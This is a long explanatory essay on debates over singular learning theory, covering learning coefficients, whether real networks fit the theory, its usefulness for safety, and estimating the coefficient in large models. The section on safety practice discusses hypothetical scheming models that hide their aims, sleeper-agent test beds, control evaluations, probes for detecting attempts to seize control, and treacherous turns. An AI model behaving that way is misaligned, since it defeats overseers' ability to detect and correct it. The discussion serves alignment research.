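Skalse offered a rival explanation based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function on some fixed universal computer. If a network's weights are picked at random, the chance of getting a particular function is very roughly 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. A function that takes 20 bits to describe would then turn up about a thousand times as often as one that takes 30. On this account, SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. Together these claims would explain why networks find simple functions without using learning coefficients.

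A reader objected that this does not single out neural networks either. If a map is easy to describe and a function takes up a large share of its parameter space, then the map, plus a few bits to locate that share, is a short description of the function. Complex functions therefore cannot be common under any simple map, including the polynomial one. But this argument does not show that simple functions are common, and a map can give many of them little or no parameter space. Skalse's sketch does not explain why networks leave out so few of the simple functions that matter in practice, and Murfet's theory has a gap at about the same place.

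Kolmogorov complexity and the learning coefficient λ also measure different quantities. In Murfet's account, Kolmogorov complexity is the information needed once, to specify a program from scratch, whereas λ is the additional information needed each time the error is halved.

The learning coefficient has a proven connection to program length in one setting. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) studies Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It replaces each symbol of a machine's code with a probability distribution over symbols, and the machine draws a fresh sample whenever it reads that position. This turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space where learning coefficients can be defined. Symbols that the computation never uses can vary freely, so the length of the shortest program sets an upper limit on the coefficient.

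The coefficient can be lower than that limit suggests. For example, a program might compute a result three times and take a majority vote. If each attempt independently has a 0.01 probability of error, the vote has an error probability of only about 0.0003. Voting takes extra code, but small errors in the code then hardly affect the output, which makes the loss flatter. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) relates the shape of the loss around a program to the effects of such errors, and shows that two programs computing the same function can have different geometries, so the posterior can give one more weight than the other. Simplicity in this sense includes robustness, which program length does not measure.

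### Flat spots in the right places

Hoogland replied to Skalse that the polynomial model is unrepresentative. Its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas the interesting symmetries in neural networks exist only at some settings of the weights. For example, the graph of a small ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them disappears from the graph. That joint can then slide along the line, as far as the next joint, without changing the network's output. A function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to slide, so simpler functions have more degeneracy.

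Another reader made a similar argument about spare neurons. A learner with four neurons has extra freedom if a network with three generated the data, but not if fitting the data requires all four. Skalse agreed that the polynomial was pathological and that a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but held that this link was an extra assumption about networks and not a consequence of SLT.

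The one-parameter model above supports Skalse. Its flat spot is local too, at v = 0, and it favours the wrong function. Hoogland's argument holds only if the architecture's flat spots are at the simple functions, which is a claim about the parameter-function map. Hoogland hoped that most details of the map would not matter, just as physically different systems behave alike near a critical point. Skalse doubted this because architectures differ noticeably in how they generalise.

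### Is counting enough?

Five months before Skalse's post, Ege Erdil (2023) asked in *My impression of singular learning theory* whether the subject needs geometry. Computers store weights as finite strings of bits, so one can count how many settings of the weights compute each function, and call a function simple if many settings compute it. If SGD visits settings with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises, it will favour functions that fit well and that many settings compute.

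A reader answered with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, where the truth is the zero function. The perfect solutions form a cross and all compute the same function, but SLT also predicts that the posterior concentrates around the centre. Erdil replied that counting settings on a fine grid gives the same result if the count includes those that compute almost the zero function. It is also unclear why it would matter which setting computes the function. One possible reason is that training stops before it reaches a perfect solution. If each parameter is within 0.1 of its value at the centre, the slope of f is at most 0.01, whereas the same deviations from the point (0, 1) allow a slope as large as 0.11.

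Erdil is right that only the function matters for predicting behaviour, since two networks that compute the same function on every possible input will act alike. Their geometry might still affect how they change under further training. The practical case for the learning coefficient is that researchers can at least try to estimate an LLC by sampling, while nobody can count the settings of a large network.

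### Same training behaviour, different dispositions

Skalse's example with a single data point is a simple case of a problem that worries alignment researchers, in which models agree in training and diverge later. The functions 1 and x⁴ agree at x = 1, but at x = 2 they give 1 and 16. With only x = 1 in the data, both have a learning coefficient of 1/2. The coefficient depends on the loss over the training distribution, so it carries information about other inputs only to the extent that the architecture links a model's behavior on them to its behavior on the training distribution.

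This weakens the crossover argument for expecting misaligned solutions. The algebra still holds, but a heuristic that is easy to describe in words need not have the lower coefficient. Researchers can estimate the coefficients of existing networks and check whether the estimates separate networks that memorise from networks that generalise. But a link found in one architecture might not hold in another. Skalse thought it fairly likely that architectural differences could greatly change the probability that a model learns goal-directed behaviour.

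In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) tried to remove the dependence on the training distribution. For any function the network can compute, Bushnaq measures the volume of settings that match it to within ε on every possible input, not just on average over the training data. Over n examples, a Bayesian learner's total expected error is at most the function's total error, plus nε, plus the number of bits needed to locate that volume. The result holds for finite data and for inputs unlike those in training. It also treats 1 and x⁴ as different functions, and the 51-to-1 ratio above is a comparison of this kind.

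Bushnaq left open how to estimate such volumes in real networks. The bound is also hard to apply to safety because it limits only the sum of all errors, for a learner that keeps seeing correct answers. Each time the learner gives the right answer a probability of only one in a thousand, it adds about ten bits to that sum. If locating a good function takes thousands of bits, the bound allows hundreds of such mistakes, all of which could come after training.

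## The objection that real networks lie outside the theory's range

Skalse's objection would stand even if Watanabe's theorems described real networks exactly. Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher who has used LLC estimates to study small networks, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that they do not. Vaintrob accepts the theorems and is willing to treat training as Bayesian learning, but doubts that any real network sees enough data for the theorems to apply.

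### Too many parameters, too little data

The free energy formula leaves out a remainder. For a fixed network, this remainder stays bounded as the number of examples n grows, but the bound can depend on the number of parameters in any way. Vaintrob points out that in the worst case, both the error and the amount of data needed to make it negligible are exponentially large in some power of the number of parameters.

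Convergence can be slow even with two parameters. For the cross, w₁²w₂², the posterior eventually concentrates at the centre. But only about 18% of its weight lies where both parameters are below 0.1 in size with 10,000 examples, and about 42% with a million. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse raised a related doubt about whether we can understand a network's possible behaviours by examining a finite number of highly singular points. Their dominance depends on the infinite-data limit and on a smoothness condition that networks with ReLUs violate.

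Vaintrob also argues that small changes to the loss can remove singularities. Adding 0.001w² to the loss w⁴ raises the learning coefficient from 1/4 to the regular value of 1/2, and an even smaller positive multiple of w² would have the same effect. Real losses contain many such terms because a network only approximates the function it is learning. A few exact symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, remain however the data change, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with the degeneracy that researchers measure.

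This example also shows how a nearly singular loss can behave like a singular one. The added term matters only where the loss is below about 0.000001, so it has little effect until n reaches about a million. An exact average gives an LLC estimate of 0.27 when nβ is 10,000 and 0.49 when it is a hundred million. At 10,000, the singular approximation is good and the true limit is misleading. Vaintrob grants that the two general points are not strong on their own, since worst cases often don't occur in practice, and so turns to particular models.

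### Modular addition

Vaintrob cites an analysis of networks trained with squared error on modular addition, the clock arithmetic described earlier. The analysis uses mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with very many similar parts. A physicist works out how one typical part behaves under the average influence of the rest, without tracking how every part affects every other, then treats all the parts as independent draws from the resulting distribution. The approximation improves as the number of parts grows. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies a version of mean-field theory to training, in a limit where the numbers of parameters and examples increase together at a fixed ratio. Watanabe's limit instead holds the number of parameters fixed.

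In modular addition, the parts are neurons. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are random draws from the same distribution, and the neurons' errors average out, so the network's output is nearly right. The leading part of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron. Vaintrob reports that sampling experiments confirm this, and that the prediction should hold until n is exponential in the number of neurons. No region around a single singular point dominates the total.

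Vaintrob adds that the amount per neuron is a numerical integral, whereas a learning coefficient must be a rational number. This is weak evidence, because estimates at finite n needn't be rational even when the singularity is exact. (The estimate for the cross was 0.39.) A much stronger objection is that a calculation with no singular point gives the correct free energy.

### Matrices without a gap

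The second case concerns matrices. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, a name unrelated to singular models. Engineers often save computing power by replacing a large matrix with a product of two thinner ones, which works well if most of its singular values are small. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is used to fine-tune large models. Vaintrob treats part of this process as a small learning problem in which the product of two trainable matrices must match a fixed target.

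This problem has an exact formula for the Bayesian answer, which can be used to check SLT's prediction. If some of the target's singular values are exactly zero, the problem is singular and SLT gives the free energy for large n. In trained networks, most singular values instead follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Applying SLT to such a target requires choosing a cutoff and treating every singular value below it as zero.

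That requires a large gap between the singular values kept and those dropped. The number of examples, n, must be far above 1/s² for the smallest singular value s kept, so that the data determines it, and far below 1/s² for the largest one dropped, so that it is indistinguishable from zero in the data. With α = 0.4 and a cutoff after the hundredth value, n would have to be far above 39.8 and far below 40.1, in units set by the noise, which is impossible. Moving the cutoff does not help. As n grows, the number of singular values large enough to matter grows roughly as n^(1/(2α)) until it includes all of the matrix's singular values, while SLT's coefficient for the problem stays fixed.

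Vaintrob concludes that the singular prediction fails completely here, and that even its exponent for the free energy's growth is wrong. The post omits most of the mathematics and gives two reasons the conclusion might not hold. The important contribution might come from singular values that do not follow the power law, or factorising one matrix while the rest of the network stays frozen might be a poor model of learning. The second reason seems more serious, because a network's loss does not weight all directions of a matrix equally.

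### Learning to output zero

In a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose an example that ought to favour SLT. A network with one input, one output and 128 hidden neurons has to learn to output zero. Each hidden neuron applies the smooth function tanh, and the network has 256 parameters. The singularity is exact, so the only question is whether there is enough data for the theory to apply.

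Any function the network computes is a sum of polynomials called Hermite modes. With tanh neurons, the higher modes are extremely weak. If the incoming weights are no larger than 1, the squared strength of mode k falls roughly as exp(−π√k), and only odd k occur. A mode affects learning only once n is large enough to make it detectable, and each detectable mode can add at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate. Vaintrob conjectured that the estimate grows as (log n)², which would make the free energy grow as (log n)³, and results from a sampling experiment were consistent with this.

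The post incorrectly gave the true learning coefficient as 64, which put the singular limit at an astronomical amount of data. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out the error in a reply, and Watanabe did so by email. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, July 2026) gave an exact formula for networks of this kind, which comes to about 5.65 for 128 neurons. The table applies the mode-counting argument to the old and new values. It ignores constant factors, so the last column is only a rough guide to when the estimate could first reach its limit.

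| Hidden neurons | Learning coefficient | Modes needed | Rough number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, as first claimed | 64 | 128 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 128, corrected | 5.65 | 12 | 3.5 million |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

With the correction, the original example no longer gives an astronomical number, though a wide enough network still does. Vaintrob accepted the corrected value but maintained that the fundamental issue was the same.

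Gerraty then questioned how far the example generalises. The argument depends on the learning coefficient continuing to grow with width. In two-layer linear networks, and under some conditions in ReLU networks, the coefficient stops growing once the network is wide enough, so the amount of data needed may stop growing too. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and said that some other activation functions also give low coefficients. The post's claim that the conclusion held for every analytic activation function was too broad, because that class includes linear functions.

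Watanabe also defends the importance of singularities in wide networks by comparing training all the weights with training only the last layer while the earlier weights stay random. Training only the last layer gives a regular model. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, again learning zero, its expected error on new data is about 500,000/n. Training all the weights makes the model singular and reduces the error to at most about 13,737/n, even though there are twice as many parameters to fit. So the effect of singularities doesn't vanish as networks get wider, provided that n is always much larger than the width. Vaintrob's complaint is about how much larger n must be, which the theorem doesn't specify.

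### An empirical question

Murfet had conceded much of this before Vaintrob's posts. In 2024 Murfet told Filan that nobody knows the lower-order terms in the formula, and that they could in principle prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. Murfet called it "kind of an empirical question" whether the asymptotics matter for very large models, but thought there was a reasonable case that they do. As evidence, Murfet pointed to transformers with about three million parameters, whose training divides into stages that are mostly not visible in the loss curve. But observing such stages does not establish what causes them, since physicists also find abrupt transitions in systems without singularities of this kind.

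A more direct test is to estimate the LLC at many values of nβ. If one singularity controls the result, the estimate should level off. Vaintrob believes it comes nowhere near levelling off in the cases researchers care about, but gives measurements only for the tanh network. A slow drift would not settle the matter, because even for the cross, the exact value is only 0.44 when nβ is a million, and its limit is 0.5. A steady rise over many orders of magnitude of nβ, past any plausible coefficient, would be much harder to reconcile with the singular account.

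There is also a gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Skalse thinks it matters little, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Levine cites a derivation by Khan and Rue of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, and in some small experiments SGD visits solutions in the same order as the posterior does. The regression networks that never left the simpler solution are evidence against this similarity, as is a reader's observation that networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise when they could generalise. Skalse answered that memorising solutions have some posterior weight too, so the test is whether they turn up more often than that weight implies. Levine calls the relationship between SGD and Bayesian learning a central open question and proposes starting with deep linear networks, where formulas describe training exactly. In these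 networks the loss falls in steps, pausing near saddles, which are points from which it can still fall in some directions. The LLC is not defined at a saddle, so someone must first find the right substitute and then check whether it rises as the loss falls. The evidence seems good enough to use Bayesian theory as a guide to experiments, but not to treat its predictions as guarantees about a particular training run.

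### What would survive

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about most of the experiments that go under the name of SLT. These include Timaeus's measurements of attention heads and of how networks respond to changes in their data, and Vaintrob's own work with Nina Panickssery, in which LLC estimates distinguished networks that memorise modular addition from those that generalise. Vaintrob considers these sound results in the statistical physics of learning. They rely on general links between Bayesian learning, information and thermodynamics, and do not depend on the singular limit. In Vaintrob's view, it is a mistake to explain them by singularities or to call the estimate a "learning coefficient".

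Vaintrob would rather use the physicists' terms free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, as some theorists already do. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) shows that the quantity ν in Watanabe's generalisation formula measures how the free energy curves as the inverse temperature changes, so ν is a response coefficient like those physicists measure in materials.

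For alignment, the tools would survive better than the forecasts. The posterior still favours whichever region has the lower free energy, so a simple, misaligned solution can still beat an accurate, aligned one. But the term λ log n has to give way to a sum over scales. Up to a constant,

free energy ≈ n · L(w\*) + ∫ λ̂ d(log n),

where λ̂ is the LLC estimate at each scale. If λ̂ never changes, the integral is λ log n again.

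In the earlier example, with an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.001, the accurate solution overtook the simple one at about 670,000 examples. Suppose researchers measure a gap of 50 at that scale, but the gap grew from zero in proportion to log n. The simple solution's accumulated advantage is then half as large, and the crossover comes at about 296,000 examples. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from one measurement, so to forecast when a network will switch from a bad solution, they need estimates across the whole range of dataset sizes.

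Developers would also lose the prospect of applying a theorem to a frontier model on the grounds that its loss has a certain singularity. Vaintrob still expects singularities to matter in real networks, but only within small groups of variables, such as the few frequencies that a network uses for modular addition, and only after one has accounted for most of the parameters. Vaintrob compares them to symmetry in physics, an idealisation that led physicists to phenomena that also occur in systems without symmetry.

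Vaintrob accepts the singular account for models with around twenty parameters, and for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks. Levine poses an open problem about a quadratic network that adds numbers modulo p. Some of its perfect solutions are readable, meaning that each active neuron handles a single frequency. Levine asks for a proof that, near such a solution, every perfect solution with the lowest LLC is readable in the same way, or for a counterexample. The first case to settle has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would show that a solution can have a low LLC without a readable mechanism, even where the theory should work best.

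## The objection that it will not improve safety in practice

Someone could accept that Watanabe's theorems are true and describe real networks, and still doubt that they will make any AI system safer. A reader made this case in July 2024 in the comments under *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), a short explainer for newcomers. The reader claimed low confidence and little knowledge of the subject, but the objections were specific enough that Murfet wrote several long replies.

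The sceptic's main complaint was that no proposed use of the theory seemed both plausible and considerably useful. The sceptic agreed that understanding SGD better is probably good for safety, but said that many other projects could reduce risk more directly.

### Predictions that anyone could check

A character in Järviniemi's dialogue asks how useful the theory is in practice, and the answer is a list of experiments. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers and found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without changing the weights, emerges in discrete stages. They identified, partly by tracking the LLC, stages in which a three-million-parameter language model learned common pairs of tokens and later formed the induction circuit. The list also includes Vaintrob and Panickssery's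 LLC estimates for modular addition.

The sceptic granted that such experiments show some of the theory's non-trivial predictions to be correct, but denied that they show the theory to be useful. Researchers can find out when a transformer becomes good at something by testing it at intervals during training, and whether a network has memorised the answers to arithmetic problems by giving it new ones. A theory would be much more useful where nobody can run the direct test, but the sceptic saw no resemblance between these experiments and such cases.

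Järviniemi largely agreed that SLT had not yet revealed anything deep about a real trained model that other methods could not have found, and was unsure how the learning coefficient could predict generalisation better than behavioural tests do. He was more hopeful that it could show researchers where to look, if a training run contains a manageable number of important changes.

Murfet replied that the sceptic was judging a calibration exercise as if it were meant to produce discoveries. The team had chosen networks whose development it could verify by other means, because it first had to establish that LLC estimates reflect something real. Murfet also argued that a fundamental theory confirmed by experiments supports far more conclusions than experiments alone, and that machine learning is full of one-off findings that led to no further progress.

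This is a good argument if the experiments confirm the same theory that researchers later rely on. Vaintrob's objection makes that doubtful. If the objection is right, each success is evidence for the measuring tool but little evidence for forecasts based on the singular limit.

The sceptic also suspected that almost any test for large changes in a network would detect the stages in the small transformer. Murfet answered with a less obvious prediction, made in 2023 from the free energy formula, that there would be stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. The experiments on small transformers found one such stage in the language models and two in networks trained on linear regression.

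The formula can produce a stage like this when two regions of parameter space fit the data equally well. Their loss terms cancel, and the log-odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient are

Δλ · log n − c,

where Δλ is the LLC gap, as before, and c collects the terms that the approximation leaves out, such as a difference in prior volume. If Δλ is 5 and c is 50, the simpler region takes over when log n reaches 10, at about 22,000 examples, and the loss does not change at all. Nobody knows c for a real network, so the formula shows that such stages can happen without saying when.

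Murfet accepted that some other number, perhaps the size of the weights in a particular layer, might have shown the same changes. But a researcher could track thousands of numbers, and without the LLC curve would have little reason to connect any one of them with a change in what the network computes. In the second of the two regression stages, even the total curvature of the loss did not seem to show the change. This is a fair answer to the claim that the findings were easy to get, but it doesn't answer the complaint about usefulness. The team only partly understood what had changed in those stages, and detecting a change is of limited help if nobody can interpret it.

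### No schemer to practise on

Murfet then turned to a claim from the sceptic's other writing that, without substantial advances in science, researchers are unlikely to find methods that make AI much safer than baseline methods do, except for improvements that would show up in black-box control evaluations. The baselines were RLHF and probes. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, in this case to detect an attempt to seize control. Black-box control evaluations test whether a model, assumed to be as badly misaligned as it could be, is capable enough to cause problems despite the safeguards around it. Murfet asked why the baselines could not improve dramatically.

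The sceptic's answer concerned models that scheme, meaning that they hide their aims and actively work against the people studying them. If a model tends to flatter its users, engineers can improve their method by trial and error. They measure the flattery, change the method and measure again, often on the very model they plan to release. They cannot do the same for scheming, because nobody has a scheming model's internals to test on. Researchers can build stand-ins, but it is hard to make these similar enough, and a method tuned on them may depend on features that a real schemer would lack. Researchers therefore have little chance to show that elaborate methods work better than simple ones, and the simplest may be close to the best that trial and error can achieve.

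Murfet's planned projects included estimating LLCs in one such stand-in, "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers train to hide a bad behaviour until a trigger appears. The test-bed argument applies here too, because researchers train in the hidden behaviour using a known training set, whereas a schemer would have acquired its aims in a way nobody intended. The two might look quite different in the loss landscape.

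The sceptic pointed out an exception to this argument. Researchers might establish a property of models so robust that they could rely on it in a schemer without having seen one, but that would be a fundamental scientific advance. Proponents of SLT are trying to provide roughly this. The lack of a test bed therefore counts against tinkering with internals but makes a successful theory more valuable. The sceptic was more doubtful than Murfet about the value of improving understanding in general, and of fundamental science without a clearer account of how it would help. Murfet agreed that this explained much of their disagreement. The sceptic attributed the difference to messy heuristics and views about how progress in deep learning happens, and did not think it unreasonable for some people to work on fundamental science, particularly if AI speeds up the research.

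The sceptic had also moved somewhat from the original position, partly because of latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This method came from ordinary empirical work, so it weakens the claim that baselines are near their limit but does not support SLT.

Murfet saw the weakness of current fine-tuning as a reason for hope. Instruction tuning and RLHF seem to make only shallow changes to what a network represents and computes. Murfet suggested that representations "mature" and become rigid during training, and that this might be reversible, much as proteins called Yamanaka factors can turn a mature cell back into something like a stem cell. Murfet offered this as possibly naive speculation, and nobody in the exchange described an experiment that had achieved it. Murfet added that better baseline alignment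 would help even people who plan to rely on control, since they could get more useful work out of a confined model.

Another reader defended the research on the grounds that some models could be dangerous during testing, or even during training, so a behavioural test might come too late. This reader argued that few approaches other than SLT could hope to support strong statements about a model before its training ends. Someone replied by naming other theoretical programs with the same ambition, and added that the argument matters less if AI systems of roughly human ability will align their successors.

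Proponents did not claim to have reached this point. In AXRP's episode *38.2* (November 2024), Hoogland said that a better-developed theory might make it possible to detect a model planning a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, and hoped to answer that kind of question "someday".

### S-shaped curves

In 2024, the most concrete proposed use of singular learning theory for safety was to detect and classify phase transitions during training. The sceptic doubted that this would work in large models. Overall performance averages over many skills, each with its own S-shaped learning curve, so changes may be happening everywhere all the time. The behaviours that matter most for safety may be spread across much of the network and build up through many tiny steps. Murfet took this concern seriously and presented the work on measuring attention heads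 separately as a response to it.

They also differed over how sudden the known transitions are. Järviniemi expected most of them to take relatively few training steps. The sceptic replied that all the known examples seem to take more than about 5% of training when steps are counted on a logarithmic scale. These statements are compatible, because a transition of a given logarithmic length takes far fewer steps early in training than late. In a run of 50,000 steps, 5% of the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.7. A transition of that length starting at step 1,000 would end near step 1,720 and take up only 1.4% of the run. One at the end of the run would start near step 29,000 and take up about 42%.

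The reader who questioned Timaeus in 2023 about transitions in larger networks also objected that people say "phase transition" when they have only observed a loss curve that plateaus, drops and plateaus again. In physics the term implies a particular mechanism, and the reader wanted people to say which sense they meant, including when citing others' work.

S-shaped curves have a simpler possible cause. Some tasks require several parts of a network to be right at once. An attention head, for example, needs suitable weights to determine both where it attends and what it copies from there. Until one part is roughly right, improving the other hardly helps. The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, whose product should equal 1. Suppose both start at 0.01 and move continuously down the gradient of the loss (1 − ab)²/2. After 2 units of time the loss is still 99% of its initial value. After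 4 units it is 59%, and after 6 it is 0.3%. A model that had to learn only one number would have removed 98% of its loss in the first 2 units. The sceptic of 2024 thought this account fully explained the stages in the small language model and was easier to reason about than SLT.

In the example, the long plateau occurs near a = b = 0, where the loss is flat to first order in every direction. Murfet and the reader agreed that this makes it a dynamical transition in Murfet's sense. Murfet also proposed a way to investigate, in larger networks, whether a Bayesian transition lies behind such a curve. With enough data, the main requirement is that the later, more accurate solution has a higher LLC than the earlier one, and researchers can estimate both. The example shows a difficulty with this test, because the LLC is not defined at a saddle such as a = b = 0, which leaves no earlier coefficient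 to compare.

Sympathetic readers also had trouble with the term "phase transition". In *singular learning theory and bridging from ml to brain*, a dialogue with a researcher who had ambitious plans for the theory, kave did not understand what people found exciting about phase transitions. By March 2024 proponents were also using more neutral terms. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes "developmental stages" separated by critical points or bifurcations, where a system's behaviour changes in kind. It traces the observation of such stages in simple networks to work by Baldi and Hornik in 1989, long before anyone applied SLT to alignment.

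One reader of the 2023 agenda thought that it undersold the importance of sudden changes. When a network changes slowly, observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. Extrapolation fails when the change is sudden, so a safety team most needs to catch those moments. This is a good reason to monitor training closely, but it applies equally to sudden changes that have nothing to do with the posterior. The dispute over terminology therefore matters only to someone who wants to credit SLT with the warning.

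Murfet had described how the plan could fail even if transitions are real. Transitions probably come in many sizes, and the large ones, such as the onset of in-context learning, are easy to find without new theory. If all the transitions that matter for alignment are small, finding them could take too much computing power or much more sophisticated methods.

Kosoy's review of the agenda was much friendlier. Kosoy praised the attempt to understand deep learning "head on" with serious mathematics, and the balance of theory and experiment, but was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study and would have chosen generalisation instead. Alignment methods have to generalise correctly from limited data, and developers need to know which conditions guarantee this, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. More speculatively, Kosoy suggested that a sufficiently universal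 theory of generalisation might help infer people's values from their behaviour, because those values produce behaviour through a learning process.

Kosoy also suggested a way to close the gap between Bayesian inference and practical training. Researchers could study a tractable sampling method that approaches the posterior over time, and look for a geometric quantity that controls how long this takes, just as the learning coefficient controls how much data a learner needs. This would help with the sceptic's objection only if the result improved predictions about particular models.

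### What would change the sceptic's mind

Murfet asked whether the sceptic would be persuaded if SLT made non-trivial statements about what instruction tuning and RLHF do to models, and experiments then verified them. The sceptic said they would change their mind substantially if SLT made interesting predictions in some particular case, or if it notably improved people's ability to predict how a model will behave later, even for only some kinds of case.

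The standard is modest, since meeting it requires neither a proof of safety nor success with a scheming model. But the sceptic's first complaint implies a comparison with methods that take less work. If an afternoon of ordinary testing already shows which of ten fine-tuned models is easiest to misuse, an LLC ranking that agrees with the tests adds nothing. To be useful, the ranking would have to predict failures that the tests miss or find only later.

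Murfet did not claim that the work had met this standard. As a mathematician, Murfet felt that it had already come most of the way from pure theory to practice, but conceded that "the proof is in the pudding and the pudding has yet to arrive". Some of the questions raised in that exchange were still open two years later. LOGML's *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, a 2026 project proposal, suggests fine-tuning language models with different safety techniques and tracking the LLC as the models change. The project would test whether the resulting curves are related to how easily users can jailbreak the models (talk them into breaking their rules).

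## Can the coefficient be measured reliably in large models?

A project that tracks the LLC during fine-tuning, like the one LOGML proposes, needs accurate estimates. Mathematicians know the true LLC for linear networks (networks without nonlinear functions), and estimates for these are accurate at up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for a language model, where the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Researchers can still compare checkpoints of one model if they keep the settings fixed, but they have to assume the errors are similar at each checkpoint.

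### Choosing the settings

The estimator samples weights near the trained ones, averages how much the loss rises, and multiplies that average by nβ. With n = 1,000,000 and the theoretical setting β = 1/ln n, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 724. An error of 0.001 in that average changes the estimate by about 72.

Such errors are easy to make. If the loss on a single example typically varies by 1 around its mean, an average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01. If a researcher measured the trained network's loss that way, the estimate of the coefficient would be uncertain by about 724, which is as large as the coefficient itself. Using the same examples for the trained weights and the sampled ones removes much of this noise, because examples with high loss at the trained weights usually have high loss at nearby weights too.

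A lower nβ makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the loss. At nβ = 30, which both Carroll and colleagues and Urdshals and colleagues used, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the estimate by only 0.3. But the theoretical rule gives 30 only for a dataset of about 150 examples. Urdshals and colleagues abandoned the rule because it did not produce stable estimates in their setting. They cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature controls the resolution at which the loss landscape is measured. A lower nβ lets the sampler reach points with higher loss, so it measures the landscape at a coarser scale.

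The strength of the pull back to the trained weights, γ, also matters. It keeps the sampler from wandering off to a different solution, but it lowers the estimate. A direction in which the loss rises as a·w² should add 1/2 to the coefficient. With the pull, it adds

½ · 1 / (1 + γ / (2a·nβ)).

At nβ = 30 and the γ of 0.01 that Carroll and colleagues used, a direction with a = 1 adds almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate. At the same nβ and the γ of 300 that Urdshals and colleagues used, it adds 1/12, and only directions with a above 5 add more than 1/4, which is half of their full share.

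The step size ε must be small enough for the steepest direction. Ignoring the pull, each step multiplies the displacement in a direction by 1 − ε·a·nβ and adds noise. If ε·a·nβ is 1, the average rise in loss is twice its correct value. If it is above 2, the steps overshoot by growing amounts and the chain of samples diverges.

The gentlest directions then determine how many steps the chain needs. Carroll and colleagues ran 4,000 steps of size 0.00005 and discarded the first 2,500 as "burn-in", the period before the chain settles. By the end of burn-in, a direction with a = 1 has reached 99.9% of its full spread. One with a = 0.01 has reached 7%, and only 11% by the end of the chain, so it adds about 0.05 to the estimate when it should add nearly 1/2. These figures leave out the extra noise from small batches, but they show that a short chain, like a strong pull, makes the estimate miss much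 of what the gentle directions should add.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used much longer chains to compare samplers on linear networks. The table shows how widely practice varies.

| Setting | Carroll and colleagues | Hitchcock and Hoogland | Urdshals and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformers, 2.65 million parameters | Linear networks, up to about 100 million | Language model, 6.9 billion |
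| nβ | 30 | About 72,400 | 30 |
| Pull γ | 0.01 | 1 | 300 |
| Step size | 0.00005 | A range of values | 0.000003 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 500 | 32 |
| Chains | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | 50,000 | 100 |

The step sizes are not directly comparable because Urdshals and colleagues' sampler rescales the step for each weight. LLCs from different columns are not comparable either.

To check convergence, researchers plot the loss along each chain to see whether it has stopped rising, compare independent chains, and look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate barely changes. Carroll and colleagues chose their settings from such a sweep and used the loss plots to set the burn-in. These checks catch gross failures but can miss slow convergence, because a direction that goes from 7% to 11% of its spread in 1,500 steps adds almost no visible slope to the loss plot.

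### How estimates fail

An estimated learning coefficient can be negative, even though the true coefficient never is. This happens whenever the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the trained weights, which means the trained weights were not at a minimum for the data in use.

A small leftover slope in the loss can greatly lower the estimate. Suppose the loss still falls by 0.001 per unit of distance in one direction, with nβ at 72,400 and γ at 100. The sampler drifts about 0.72 units downhill, the loss falls by 0.00072, and the estimate drops by 52. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the same slope would lower the estimate by only 0.000003. Coarse settings therefore get rid of negative estimates, but the LLC is still defined only at a minimum, so a positive estimate at a mid-training checkpoint may not be an LLC.

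This matters because researchers mostly want to follow the LLC during training, before the network has settled. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) had to modify the estimator to follow linear networks as they moved from one saddle point to the next. The modified estimate rose each time the loss fell and the network learned a more complicated matrix, so it detected real changes, though in this case the loss curve showed them too.

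Chains can also diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that existing proofs of convergence for SGLD do not cover even linear networks with two or more layers. The proofs require the slope of the loss to grow at most in proportion to distance. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the slope can grow as the cube of the distance. An earlier theorem shows that a simpler version of the method, which uses the whole dataset at each step, diverges when the slope grows this fast. In practice, samplers that start at a good solution often stay near it long enough to give useful answers. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem to explain why.

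### Networks with known coefficients

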